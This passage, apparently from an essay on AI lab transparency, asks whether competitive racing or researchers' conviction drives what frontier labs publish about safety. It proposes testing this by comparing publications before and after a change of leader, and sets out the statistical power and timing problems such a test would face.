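| staff conviction | useful safety results, including embarrassing ones | publication continues when it hurts the lab, and falls when particular people leave |

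If racing drives what labs disclose, disclosure should depend on a lab's position in the race and on what a rival could do with the information. A lab that moves ahead would become more secretive about capability but keep sharing safety methods that are fully separable from it. Position should matter less if researchers publish to advance their careers or because they believe they should.

The reports that California requires can be explained without a race, except where a lab goes beyond what the law demands. It is harder to tell why OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, because the tests could have impressed customers and regulators, satisfied the labs' own researchers and revealed weaknesses in a competitor's product, all at once.

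Who a lab tells about its sharing can help to separate these motives. In the biotechnology cases, ImmuLogic and another small firm, Repligen, used their press releases to highlight the control they had kept, and won praise from analysts. A lab needs a similar public announcement to impress investors or customers, but it can send the method privately if it only wants to prevent a rival's accident. Private sharing is therefore better evidence of that second motive, though outsiders are less likely to see it.

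### A test for the next change of leader

Researchers could compare what a lab publishes before and after it gains or loses the lead. They would count only cases where the lead passed from one firm to another, and would compare the lab with others whose position stayed the same. Outside experts who didn't know which lab had written a paper, or when, would separately rate how much it could help a rival's capability and safety.

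If a lab that took the lead published less capability research but as many separable safety methods as before, that would support the secrecy models. If it published more of both, success had probably brought it more staff and attention. If it published less of both, it might have feared that sharing safety methods would keep a weak rival in the race, or it might have moved its researchers to other work. If neither changed, that would point to motives such as staff conviction, unless the lab didn't regard first place on an index as a real lead.

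There may be too few changes of leader to give a clear answer. Suppose a lab publishes four safety papers a month, and taking the lead cuts that by a quarter. It would publish 24 papers in the six months before and 18 in the six months after. If the numbers vary as random counts usually do, the difference of 6 is smaller than its standard error of about 6.5. Researchers would need about nine changes of leader for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If taking the lead halved the lab's output, two would be enough.

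The periods after some lead changes also overlap. Google took the lead on 18 November 2025 and lost it to OpenAI on 11 December, so the six months after the first change are almost the same as the six months after the second. A safety paper can take longer to write than a lead lasts. A longer-lasting gap, such as the one between Chinese and American labs, would avoid that problem but provide even fewer changes to study.

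Timing creates another difficulty, because a lab knows about its new model before the public does. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and could have changed its publication policy then, months before the model's release showed up in the index. Labs also publish safety documents when they release a model. Researchers would have to exclude those, or a lab would appear to become more open every time it took the lead.

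Even a clear link between a lab's position in the race and what it publishes might have another cause. A lab that takes the lead may attract customers, money and political attention at the same time, and any of these could change what it publishes. Comparing labs in the same position but under different laws would help to isolate the influence of regulators, and comparing teams within one lab might help to do the same for staff.

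Public papers would also miss private exchanges, where much of the sharing to prevent accidents probably happens. The Frontier Model Forum could help by publishing, perhaps after a year's delay, how many warnings, test results and safety methods each member shared each quarter. Members could inflate these numbers with trivial items, so an independent reviewer would have to judge the contributions as well as count them.
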